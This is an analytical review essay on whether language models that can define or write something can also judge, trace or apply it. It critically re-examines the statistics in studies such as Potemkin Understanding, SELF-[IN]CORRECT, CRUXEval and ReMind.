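A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one and write one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. The paper compares defining a concept with using it, which differs from comparing generation with evaluation, because a model also generates definitions, and using a concept can mean either producing an example or judging one.

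In the researchers' opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line lacked its last word. GPT-4o filled in "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. The model therefore judged correctly and generated badly, which fits the usual pattern that judging is easier than generating. The researchers were struck by the combination of a correct explanation, a wrong word and a correct judgment, which they call irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give.

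### Questions that only someone with the concept can answer

An exam can't test a student's understanding of the haiku on every possible poem, so it tests a few cases, and the examiner infers from those how the student would do on the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a single question can expose it.

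In the formal version, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation *f* labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f\**, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a smallest set S of texts for which the following is true:

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f\*

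A person who gets everything in S right therefore has the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in S right but differs from *f\** elsewhere, and each text on which it differs is a potemkin. If F_l is the set of interpretations that models can have, exams built for people are valid for models when F_l = F_h. (Strictly, it would be enough for every misunderstanding a model can have to be one that some person could have.)

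The logic holds, but it doesn't identify the keystones. The researchers use only the definition in their benchmark, reasoning that people who can clearly define a haiku have understood it. A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* likewise points out that academic exams do not always reflect students' true abilities. If some people can recite a definition but not apply it, the definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same is failing in a way that people also do. In the conference version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues themselves set a higher standard for the haiku, saying they would trust someone who can define it "and provide a few examples".

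They did test larger keystones, in a simulation that added correct verdicts on up to four examples to the correct definition. They then counted a concept as understood if the model also answered ten further questions. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples, which they describe as a modest gain. But the test is severe if the model has to get all ten right, because a model that is right 91 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would do so only about 40 per cent of the time.

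### The benchmark and its rescaled column

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as analogy and slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept once, and the researchers themselves graded the definitions. Of the 224 definitions, 211 (94.2 per cent) were correct. The researchers then gave each model three tasks on the concepts it had defined correctly.

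- Classifying: the model decides whether an example is a true instance of the concept. The examples include entries from recent poetry competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- Generating: the model writes an instance that meets additional constraints, for example one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
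- Editing: the model changes something so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance. Asked for a line that would add the sunk cost fallacy to a post, Qwen2-VL wrote "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is close to the opposite.

The overall failure rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin rates, are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version has 0.44 for classifying, apparently by mistake, since the seven models' rates are the same in both versions and average 0.55.) The classifying rate is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate, which makes 1 equivalent to guessing. The models gave the wrong verdict about 27 per cent of the time.

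The LessWrong post also mentions the doubling, which it describes as a way to make the numbers bigger, but it mistakenly halves all three columns. Two models have a generating rate of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if every attempt failed. The generating and editing rates are therefore plain error rates and should not be halved.

Averaging the seven models within each domain gives the following percentages.

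| Domain | Classifying, doubled | Classifying, actual errors | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 55 | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 42 | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 69 | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Overall | 55 | 27 | 40 | 40 |

The models made errors in 27 per cent of cases when classifying instances and 40 per cent when generating them. Doubling the classification error rate reverses this order, and the doubled figure can't simply be dismissed, since it allows for lucky guesses. The order also depends on the scale for literary techniques. On both scales, generating is harder in game theory and classifying is harder for psychological biases.

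The difference between the last two domains probably comes from the test items. To generate an example of a bias, a model can invent a textbook case, but to classify one it has to read someone's account of a quarrel and match the majority judgment of three psychologists, who may have disagreed among themselves. In game theory, the constraints make generating hard. One prompt requires a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing), possibly with no number repeated. A model that fails this may still know what Pareto optimality is.

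This benchmark doesn't test production and recognition on the same items, so it can't show that the models produce instances of a concept better than they recognise them. It does show that they explain concepts much better than they use them, however one measures use. Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction for reasoning about other agents. They argue that a model can be good at predicting what a partner will do without being good at adapting to that partner, or the reverse.

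### The missing human scores

The study didn't give these tasks to people, so it didn't test the claim that people would not fail in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether the tasks might be too hard for people and concluded "qualitatively" that they are not. They support this with failures they selected as mistakes humans typically would not make. In one, GPT-4o correctly states that the first line of a haiku has five syllables, then fills the blank in "___ man" with "Old", which gives a line of two syllables.

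I expect nearly everyone who can state that rule to avoid the mistake, but I'm much less sure about other items. One game theory prompt requires a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random and neither can gain by changing their probabilities, and fixes one player's probability of taking the first action. To build such a game, you choose the other player's payoffs to make that player indifferent between their options. Many students can define the equilibrium without realizing this.

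The LessWrong post also asks for a human baseline, but its writer guesses that people's error rate would probably be lower than 20 to 30 per cent, and takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. That seems a fair reading. The researchers do not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms.

### Incoherence

A model that fails to use a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept, then asked each model in separate queries whether each of its own outputs was an instance. Li and colleagues' generator-validator consistency is the same kind of test. The incoherence score is twice the share of verdicts that don't match what the model set out to write, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance-level agreement.

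GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself in 32 per cent of its outputs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, or about 5 contradictions in 320 outputs. The average was 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The researchers conclude that the failures on the benchmark come from incoherence as well as wrong understanding. The scores of individual models don't fit this conclusion well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, has an incoherence score of 0.04, yet it failed 39 per cent of the generating tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks, so disagreement between its examples and its verdicts can't be the main cause of its failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the most incoherent models, at 0.61, but has the lowest failure rates of the seven on both tasks, 23 and 29 per cent.

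### Is the automated score a lower bound?

The second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If its answer is correct, the model writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also rewrites its answers to introduce a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers. Rejecting an answer meant to be right, or accepting one meant to be wrong, counts as a potemkin. The overall score, again doubled, is 0.62, so about 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones.

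Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the verdict must be wrong, and they argue that either error reveals a misunderstanding. The measure misses wrong answers that the model accepts, so the true rate can only be higher.

In the paper's own example, which fits its argument, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. The answer is right, because the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both people. The model made its mistake in grading, and the procedure correctly counted it as a mistake.

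But the argument covers only the answers that were meant to be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and then tries to spoil each answer, but 20 of the changes are so slight that the answer is still correct. A flawless judge accepts those 20. The procedure counts 20 potemkins in 200 verdicts and reports a score of 0.20, although all 100 original answers and all 200 verdicts were right. A model that can't produce a wrong answer on request sometimes does lack an understanding of the concept. But the prompt asks for an error that is subtle and yet obvious to a person who knows the concept, and a model may understand the concept and still fail to write one.

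The judge's instructions are another source of false positives, because they require everything in an answer, including the reasoning, to be completely correct. A judge that follows them can reject a correct answer over one imprecise step, so the mismatch need not reflect confusion about the concept.

Even if every unexpected verdict involved a real misunderstanding, the result would show only that at least 31 per cent of the cases contain one. Doubling a lower bound does not produce another lower bound, so the doubled figure of 0.62 does not mean that models fail at least 62 per cent of the time.

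The first step also has a problem, because a single multiple-choice question that can be answered by a lucky guess is hardly a keystone. A model that guessed correctly and then failed the follow-up questions would not know the concept, and would never have appeared to know it. Since some errors also went uncounted, the 31 per cent is best treated as an estimate that could be too high or too low. Having people check a sample of the answers, especially the spoiled ones, would show which.

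The LessWrong post describes it as puzzling that reasoning models are more coherent than others but do no better on the automated score. DeepSeek-R1 has less incoherence than DeepSeek-V3 (0.04 against 0.13) but a higher, and therefore worse, automated score (0.50 against 0.38). This may be because the two tests request different kinds of wrong output. In the incoherence test, a model can give any non-instance, even an obvious one, whereas the automated procedure requires a subtle error. A model that is better at hiding errors would then make its own test harder. This is a guess, and checking it would require separate scores for the correct answers and those with deliberate errors, which the paper doesn't give.

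### Newer models

No one seems to have rerun the 32 concepts on models from 2026. Related tests suggest that stating a rule but failing to apply it is still a common error. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in invented worlds with altered physical laws. When a model failed, it typically named the new law correctly (an exponential decay per second) but then calculated the result with a relation from ordinary physics.

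*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changed one condition in a problem so that the standard method no longer applied. Models solved 42 per cent of the hardest altered problems, which required judging whether a system had crossed into a different regime. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned the exact wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from the standard method. Allowing the models to reason narrowed the performance gap between ordinary and altered problems for every model but did not close it. In one program, a model's comments correctly described a quantity as the average over a layer, but the calculation used it as a flow through the surface.

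These two studies chose problems where a familiar method leads to the wrong answer, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. The failures may also occur because a habit of calculation overrides a rule the model has just stated, which is a simpler explanation than a facade of understanding. People make this mistake too, for instance when they drive on the wrong side of the road abroad out of habit.

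Definitions may be a weaker sign of understanding than the benchmark assumes. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions, and no model caught 69 of them. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One of these described a standby component that takes over when the primary one fails, but left out the words "in a primary element", so it didn't say what had failed. Many engineers would probably fill in the missing words without noticing. In some cases, though, a reasoning model noted the problem in its written reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway.

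## Grading answers and choosing among one's own

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* reports that some models grade answers to trivia questions less accurately than they answer the questions themselves, even though a model that compared each answer with its own should grade at least as accurately as it answers. In December 2023, Oh, Kim and colleagues gave 905 questions from the TriviaQA collection to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and Vicuna-13b, a small open model. Three of the researchers marked every answer by hand against the official one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then graded the answers without seeing the official ones.

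Each grader first wrote its own marking guide, then labelled each answer "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know". When it chose "partially correct", the researchers asked it to choose either "correct" or "incorrect". They excluded any verdict that was still undecided from the scores.

GPT-4 answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly but graded the other models' answers correctly 80 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3.5 scored 79 per cent for answering and 62 per cent for grading. PaLM-2 scored higher for grading (70 per cent) than for answering (66 per cent).

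| Whose answers | Share that were right | Graded by GPT-3.5 | Graded by GPT-4 | Graded by PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | – | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 78 | – | 79 |
| PaLM-2 | 66 | 77 | 87 | – |
| Vicuna-13b | 46 | 33 | 64 | 52 |
| Average grading score | | 62 | 80 | 70 |
| Average for always saying "correct" | | 67 | 64 | 71 |

Most of the deficit comes from grading Vicuna's answers. Without them, GPT-4 averages 87.5 at grading and GPT-3.5 averages 77.5, each within two points of its score for answering.

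Vicuna's answers were awkward to grade because it often kept writing after it had answered, inventing new questions. The researchers accepted a right answer even if irrelevant text followed it. For instance, they accepted a reply that no country borders the Sargasso Sea, although it continued with the capital of the United Arab Emirates and the currency of Japan. But the marking guide in the grading prompt reserves "correct" for answers "without unnecessary details". A grader that followed the guide would mark such a reply down, and the researchers would count that as a grading error.

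### A grader that always says "correct"

On GPT-4's answers, the rule of always saying "correct" would score 88 per cent, ten points more than GPT-3.5 did. Averaged over the models that each grader had to assess, only GPT-4 clearly beats this rule. (The comparison is approximate, because the researchers dropped the undecided verdicts.)

The rule also reproduces the pattern in the raw scores. If all three graders had approved every answer, the answering and grading scores would have been 88 and 64 for GPT-4, 79 and 67 for GPT-3.5, and 66 and 71 for PaLM-2. The two stronger models would seem to grade worse than they answer, and PaLM-2 better, even though none had judged anything. This happens because the strongest model in a group grades only answers worse than its own, while a weak model grades mostly better ones. A raw grading score therefore depends as much on the models being graded as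 on the grader, so comparing it with the grader's own answering score can't establish whether that model answers better than it grades.

Looking at right and wrong answers separately is more informative. Oh and colleagues give the counts for questions that the grader had answered correctly. On these, GPT-4 accepted 79 per cent of the other models' right answers and rejected 80 per cent of their wrong ones. GPT-3.5 accepted 86 per cent of the right answers but rejected only 32 per cent of the wrong ones. PaLM-2 accepted 91 per cent of the right answers and rejected 16 per cent of the wrong ones. However, its counts add up to more verdicts than three models' answers could supply, so they may include something else.

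A grader that compared each answer with its own would have scored close to 100 per cent on both. Even allowing for some disputes over Vicuna's rambling replies, GPT-3.5 apparently approved many wrong answers to questions it could answer. GPT-3.5 therefore looks worse when compared with a rule that marks every answer "correct", because it hardly told right answers from wrong ones, which was not clear from its modest raw deficit.

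The graders accepted 73 to 89 per cent of right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. The paper also calls this paradoxical, but it need not be. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and a grader that approves everything would accept all of these answers.

When the models graded their own answers, GPT-4 declined to call 7.7 per cent of them correct. The figure was 18 per cent for GPT-3.5 and about 4 per cent for PaLM-2. These seem to be percentages of all 905 answers, although the paper's wording suggests that they are percentages of the right answers only. GPT-3.5's total includes 141 verdicts of "I don't know", which is already more than 18 per cent of its roughly 715 right answers, or 129.

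In that case the models accepted too many of their own wrong answers. GPT-4 got 12 per cent of the questions wrong, so even if every answer it rejected was wrong, it accepted more than a third of its mistakes. PaLM-2 got 34 per cent wrong and, even on that assumption, accepted nearly nine tenths of its mistakes.

### Picking the best of several answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, avoid the problem of incomparable scales by scoring both abilities on the same set of answers. Their procedure has four steps:

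1. The model answers each question several times (four in the printed examples), with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. The researchers pick one of these answers at random and score it. This gives the generation score.
3. They show the model all of its answers, after two or three worked examples, and ask for the number of the best one. The score of that answer gives the discrimination score.
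4. They subtract the first score from the second.

In symbols, for *m* questions:

S_gen = (1/m) Σ f(g_rand(x_i), y_i)

S_disc = (1/m) Σ f(g_chosen(x_i), y_i)

DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

Here x_i is a question, y_i is its reference answer, and f is the task's usual scoring method. The answer g_rand is picked at random, and g_chosen is the one the model picked.

A model that chooses blindly gets a DG-DIFF of zero on average, so the measure needs no correction for chance. Despite the name, a zero means that the model picks no better than chance, not that it judges as well as it generates. Even slight skill at picking should push the difference above zero.

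The researchers tested 14 models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general instructions (MT-Bench, where GPT-4 awards up to ten points). They report that picking had no statistically significant advantage in 54 of 56 tests, though their table has only 55 results because they didn't run GPT-4 Turbo on the task that GPT-4 scores. The two exceptions, both on TriviaQA, were gains of 3.2 points for LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5.

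The average differences were −0.76 points on GSM8K, −0.99 on TriviaQA, +0.06 on TruthfulQA and −0.06 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The TriviaQA average is negative only because of LLaMA-2 7B, which fell from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent. In 25.8 per cent of cases it didn't reply with a usable number, so the researchers gave it the score of its worst answer. The other 13 models gained 0.2 points on average.

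On GSM8K, the chat versions of LLaMA-2 13B and 70B picked worse than chance, by 5.5 and 5.9 points. Part of the smaller model's loss came from unusable replies, which it gave 13.1 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also tried other instructions on that model, including one to "critically evaluate" the options, but it still scored far below its generation score. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples helped the LLaMA-2 chat models in some cases and hurt them in others, and adding explanations to the examples made little difference.

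The difference tended to be larger for stronger models. It was positive in 14 of the 15 results for LLaMA-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. If picking had no effect, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the paper singled these models out after seeing the results and they all answered the same questions. Still, a small advantage that recurs can be real even when hardly any of the individual tests reach significance.

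### What a difference near zero can hide

The statistical test assumes that picking has no advantage and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A result that doesn't contradict the assumption isn't evidence that it is true. On GSM8K, for example, picking raised LLaMA-2 70B's score from 44.0 to 46.2 per cent, and the chance of such a gain without any skill was 12 per cent, according to the paper. That result is compatible with no advantage, but also with an advantage of four or five points.

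Some of the reported probabilities also appear too high. LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points on TriviaQA, for which the paper lists 17,944 questions, so picking got about 250 more questions right than the random choice did. Luck would produce a gain that large less than 5 per cent of the time, even if the two choices had differed in correctness on every question, but the paper gives 7 per cent. Either the researchers used fewer questions for this test or the count of 54 is too high.

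A more basic problem is that a model's answers to the same question are often alike. Suppose a model answers 100 questions four times each. All four answers are right on 70 questions, all four are wrong on 20, and two of the four are right on the other 10.

| How the answer is picked | Right answers out of 100 | DG-DIFF |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75 | 0 |
| By a judge that is right on 8 of the 10 mixed questions | 78 | +3 |
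| By a flawless judge | 80 | +5 |

No judge could gain more than five points here. A judge that recognises all 80 wrong answers to the 20 questions with no right candidate gets no credit for it, because it must still pick one of them. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.7 points on GSM8K, from 93.6 to 94.3 per cent, but it could have gained at most 6.4. Measuring how well a model picks would also require the number of questions that had both right and wrong candidates, which the table of results doesn't include.

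Jiang and colleagues showed how much the candidates matter by making the wrong ones easier to reject. They replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong answers to the mathematics problems by 100. On TriviaQA, the discrimination score then exceeded the generation score by a large margin, and on GSM8K, discrimination improved relative to generation for every model tested. The models could therefore do the task when the wrong answers looked wrong, but they mostly couldn't find a flaw in an answer they had themselves considered likely.

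This is a useful result about self-improvement, which was the subject that interested the researchers. If a model gains almost nothing by choosing among its own answers, repeated rounds of choosing won't take it far. But it doesn't show that the models were worse at judging than at generating, except perhaps for a few weaker ones that picked worse than chance. (Two models trained with a different objective gained more from picking.)

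### Judging with one's own answer at hand

If models use their own knowledge when they grade, their verdicts should tend to be right on the questions they can answer and wrong on the others. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on individual questions. They had eleven models grade answers by three weaker ones on 21 sets of tasks, with 100 items in each. For every item, they recorded whether the judge had answered correctly itself (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the answer it graded was right (A).

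The simple correlation between G and J would be misleading. Everyone gets the easy questions right, and a judge that says "correct" too readily will then also be right about the other model's answer. The judges did say it too readily. On average over the three main datasets, they approved between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were actually right. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of A:

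r_GJ|A = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

A value of 1 would mean that the judge gives the right verdict exactly when its own answer is right. In the three main datasets, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. However, models that answered better overall also tended to judge better overall.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that a model judges badly, because a judge that is right about nearly everything, including questions it can't answer, would also show one. But the judges had a clear weakness on MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they knew the answer and the weaker model had got it wrong.

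The original prompt already instructed the judges to solve the question step by step before comparing answers. In a second version, Lin and colleagues added the judge's own earlier answer to the prompt as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5. On MMLU Pro questions where the judge had the right answer and the other model didn't, scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.97. It seems that the judges already had the knowledge they needed, but the answer they were shown influenced their reasoning.

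The higher correlation is a drawback when the judge's own answer is wrong, because a judge that relies on that answer will then reject right answers. On MMLU Pro, using their own answers as references improved the verdicts only of judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

Another risk is that the judge makes the same mistake as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company or family, because the key marked shared mistakes as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the key marked their correct answers wrong on questions the judge had missed. The effect is probably smaller for trivia, where models write their own answers and are less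 likely to give the same wrong one.

### Reasoning models

None of the three main studies above tested reasoning models. The best evidence on these models comes from *Hard2Verify*, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all graded their own proofs better than a rule that marks everything "correct". They therefore judged better than they wrote, whereas Oh's group reported the opposite for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

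The marking rules may exaggerate the advantage, because the human experts counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at the fourth step and everything after that depends on the mistake, the model scores 30 per cent for writing it. A judge that misses the mistake also scores 30 per cent, but one that spots it can follow it through the rest of the proof and score 100 per cent. Detecting a single mistake can therefore add seven correctly judged steps to the judge's score.

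The benchmark also reports scores that give right and wrong steps equal weight, so a model that always says "correct" earns 50. Over all 1,860 steps from the three models' proofs, GPT-5 scored 86.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 56.2, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.3. The low scorers approved nearly everything, as GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 did on trivia.

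More reasoning helped the same model judge better. On a related score that penalizes one-sided judges more heavily, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a vote over several quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. A single longer check seems to find mistakes that repeated short ones miss.

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, a common way of building reasoning models. They then had the models judge solutions written by another model.

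| Size of model (parameters) | Judging before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training the models to solve problems made the largest one a more accurate judge of solutions, made the middle one less accurate, and barely changed the smallest. Training them only to judge made all three more accurate, and they then solved problems about as well as the models trained to solve them. The table doesn't include the share of judged solutions that were correct, so readers can't tell how far any of these accuracy scores is above what a judge would get by always answering "correct".

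Chen and colleagues also write that even the most powerful models often can't reliably check their own work. They cite earlier studies for this claim, and the models they trained themselves had at most seven billion parameters. Their results give reason to expect that small models will judge poorly after this kind of training, but they don't outweigh the direct tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There appears to be no comparable test yet of the frontier models released in 2026.

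## Writing programs and predicting what they do

Programs are easier to score than trivia answers. Researchers can run a program on a test input to see what it does, then compare the result with the specification (the description of what the program should do) to see whether it is right on that input. They can check both a model's code and its claims about the code this way, without human raters.

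Many beginners learn to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. Here is a version in the programming language Python:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The variable `best` starts at 0, and the loop replaces it with each number in the list that exceeds it. For the list 3, 8, 5, `best` goes from 0 to 3 to 8, and the function returns 8. For −4, −2, −7, the function returns 0, because none of these numbers exceeds 0 and `best` never changes. A reader who recognises the pattern for finding the largest number will probably answer −2, which is what the usual version returns because it starts from the first number in the list instead of 0.

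Someone can show understanding of this function in at least three ways. Explaining its purpose is the easiest, because the name indicates the purpose and the mistake doesn't change it. Predicting an output, also called tracing, means following the code line by line for one particular input. Judging correctness means deciding whether the function works for every list, which successful tests can't prove, although a single failed test disproves it.

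A programmer writing the function has to know its purpose and what each line will do to the values, which amounts to tracing on a small scale. Judging correctness isn't strictly necessary, although a programmer who can't do it won't know when the work is finished. Someone who remembers the code can skip the tracing. But in students, the skills tend to go together. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez and colleagues, 2008) found that after one semester, scores for tracing code and for explaining it in plain English both correlated with scores for writing it. *A closer look at tracing, explaining and code writing skills* (2009) reports that two types of question in that exam, one of which was tracing loops, accounted for 46 per cent of the variance in writing scores. That doesn't prove that writing depends on tracing, since students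 who practise more may improve at both.

### Why writing can be easier than tracing

A model can often write a common function by reproducing a solution it saw many times in training. The six lines above also work for a list of any length, but tracing them on a list of a thousand numbers takes a thousand rounds of the loop. If a model gets each round right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 100 rounds without error only 37 per cent of the time. Most people would also fail to trace that many rounds without paper, so mistakes on long traces are weak evidence about whether a model understands its code, and mistakes on short traces are better evidence.

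Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, tested models on short programs. They had Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, write Python functions, and kept 800 that were 3 to 13 lines long and that a good programmer should be able to work through in about a minute. One task is to predict a function's output from a given input, and the other is to find any input that produces a given output.

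GPT-4 predicted 63 per cent of outputs and 67 per cent of inputs correctly when it answered directly. When it wrote out its working, it got 81.9 per cent of outputs and 74.8 per cent of inputs right. Code Llama 34B, also with working, got 46 per cent of outputs and 50 per cent of inputs right. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were on very simple code. One function returns "Half Life" for any number between 0 and 1000 except 6174, and "Not found" otherwise. Given 6173, GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" instead of "Not found", even with working.

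The study also compared tracing with writing, using published scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Base models that wrote programs better also tended to trace them better, as with the students. This pattern did not hold among models that developers had trained further on data produced with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WizardCoder 34B, which was built from Code Llama 34B, scored 73.2 per cent on HumanEval, up from Code Llama's 53.7, but did not do significantly better on *CRUXEval*. This suggests that training can improve the writing of common functions while leaving tracing nearly unchanged. The result may be weaker evidence about writing in general, because the extra training data may have resembled HumanEval's problems.

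### Programs that look right

The functions in that benchmark have no specification, so a model can't judge whether they are correct. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well models judge and trace programs that models had written to solve stated problems. They focused on "counterfeits", wrong programs that pass a weak check. On HumanEval, for instance, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10 per cent of an extended set of tests. Counterfeits are the models' own plausible mistakes, so they are hard negatives that nobody had to design.

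The researchers built 12 sets of 360 to 1,190 programs from three families of open code models, with five correct programs and five counterfeits for each problem. They gave models three tasks:

- Judging: the model reads the specification and the program and decides whether the program is correct.
- Tracing: the model predicts the program's output for a given input, without seeing the specification.
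- Repairing: the model learns only that the program fails some hidden tests, and has to fix it.

Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60 per cent of programs correctly, when guessing would get 50, and they tended to call incorrect programs correct. GPT-4 scored about 80 per cent without that bias. If the usual correction for guessing applies, the weaker models reliably judged only about 20 per cent of programs. On the same problems, the models that wrote the programs succeeded in 33 to 57 per cent of their attempts, depending on the set. Each of the weaker models therefore seems to write programs better than it judges them, but the comparison favours writing because the judges saw only plausible mistakes. Including obviously bad programs would have raised the judges' scores.

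The models were also hardly any better at judging programs for problems they usually solved than for problems they usually failed. This result doesn't depend on comparing those scales. Lin and colleagues found a similarly weak link between solving problems and judging solutions on other tasks.

In the tracing task, models did much worse when a counterfeit's output differed from a correct program's. Models other than GPT-4 often gave the correct program's output instead, in some cases more often than the counterfeit's actual output. The specification had been removed to prevent this, but the function names and comments that remained can reveal what a program is meant to do.

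GPT-4 sometimes made the same mistake. One program is supposed to check that brackets match, but its first lines return False if the text contains any closing bracket. For the text "()", GPT-4 noticed the closing bracket but reasoned that the condition didn't apply because an opening bracket came first. A working bracket checker would consider the order, but these lines don't. Another program drops the last number from the list 1, 2, 3 because it pairs up two shorter lists and stops when one runs out. GPT-4 correctly described this stopping rule, then gave all three numbers as the output.

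Repairing a broken program was usually less successful than writing a new one. In the best case, DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, repair did better than a fresh attempt on 35 of 81 problems, and in the other settings it did worse on a strong majority. A model that ignored the broken program and solved the problem again would have matched its usual success rate, so seeing the broken program apparently made the model less likely to succeed.

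Gu and colleagues found no sign that models were worse at understanding their own counterfeits than other models' counterfeits. However, they tested GPT-4 on only a few of the sets and never on its own programs.

### Tracing one's own correct programs

Gao, Peng and Ren (2025), in *ReMind*, asked models to predict the outputs of correct programs that the models themselves had written. The programs solved problems from HumanEval and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder problems from programming competitions. Every model wrote out its working. The last three entries in the table are settings of reasoning models. Each score is the percentage of programs for which the model predicted every tested output correctly.

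| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1 | 57.3 |
| o1, low effort | 96.1 | 61.6 |
| o1, high effort | 97.4 | 64.0 |

The paper describes this as a gap of up to 44.7 points between generation and reasoning, because all of the programs were correct. But the researchers had kept only problems that every model solved, which guaranteed a generation score of 100 per cent. If they had instead kept only problems on which every model predicted the outputs correctly, the models could have scored higher on reasoning than on generation.

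The scoring was also strict, because a single wrong prediction made the whole program count as a failure, and a LiveCodeBench program had 14.6 test inputs on average. With a score of 64 per cent, o1 could have predicted anywhere from roughly 64 to 97 per cent of individual outputs correctly. The results still show that a model can write a correct competition program and mispredict its output on at least one test. Reasoning models nearly closed the gap on short functions, but not on the longer programs.

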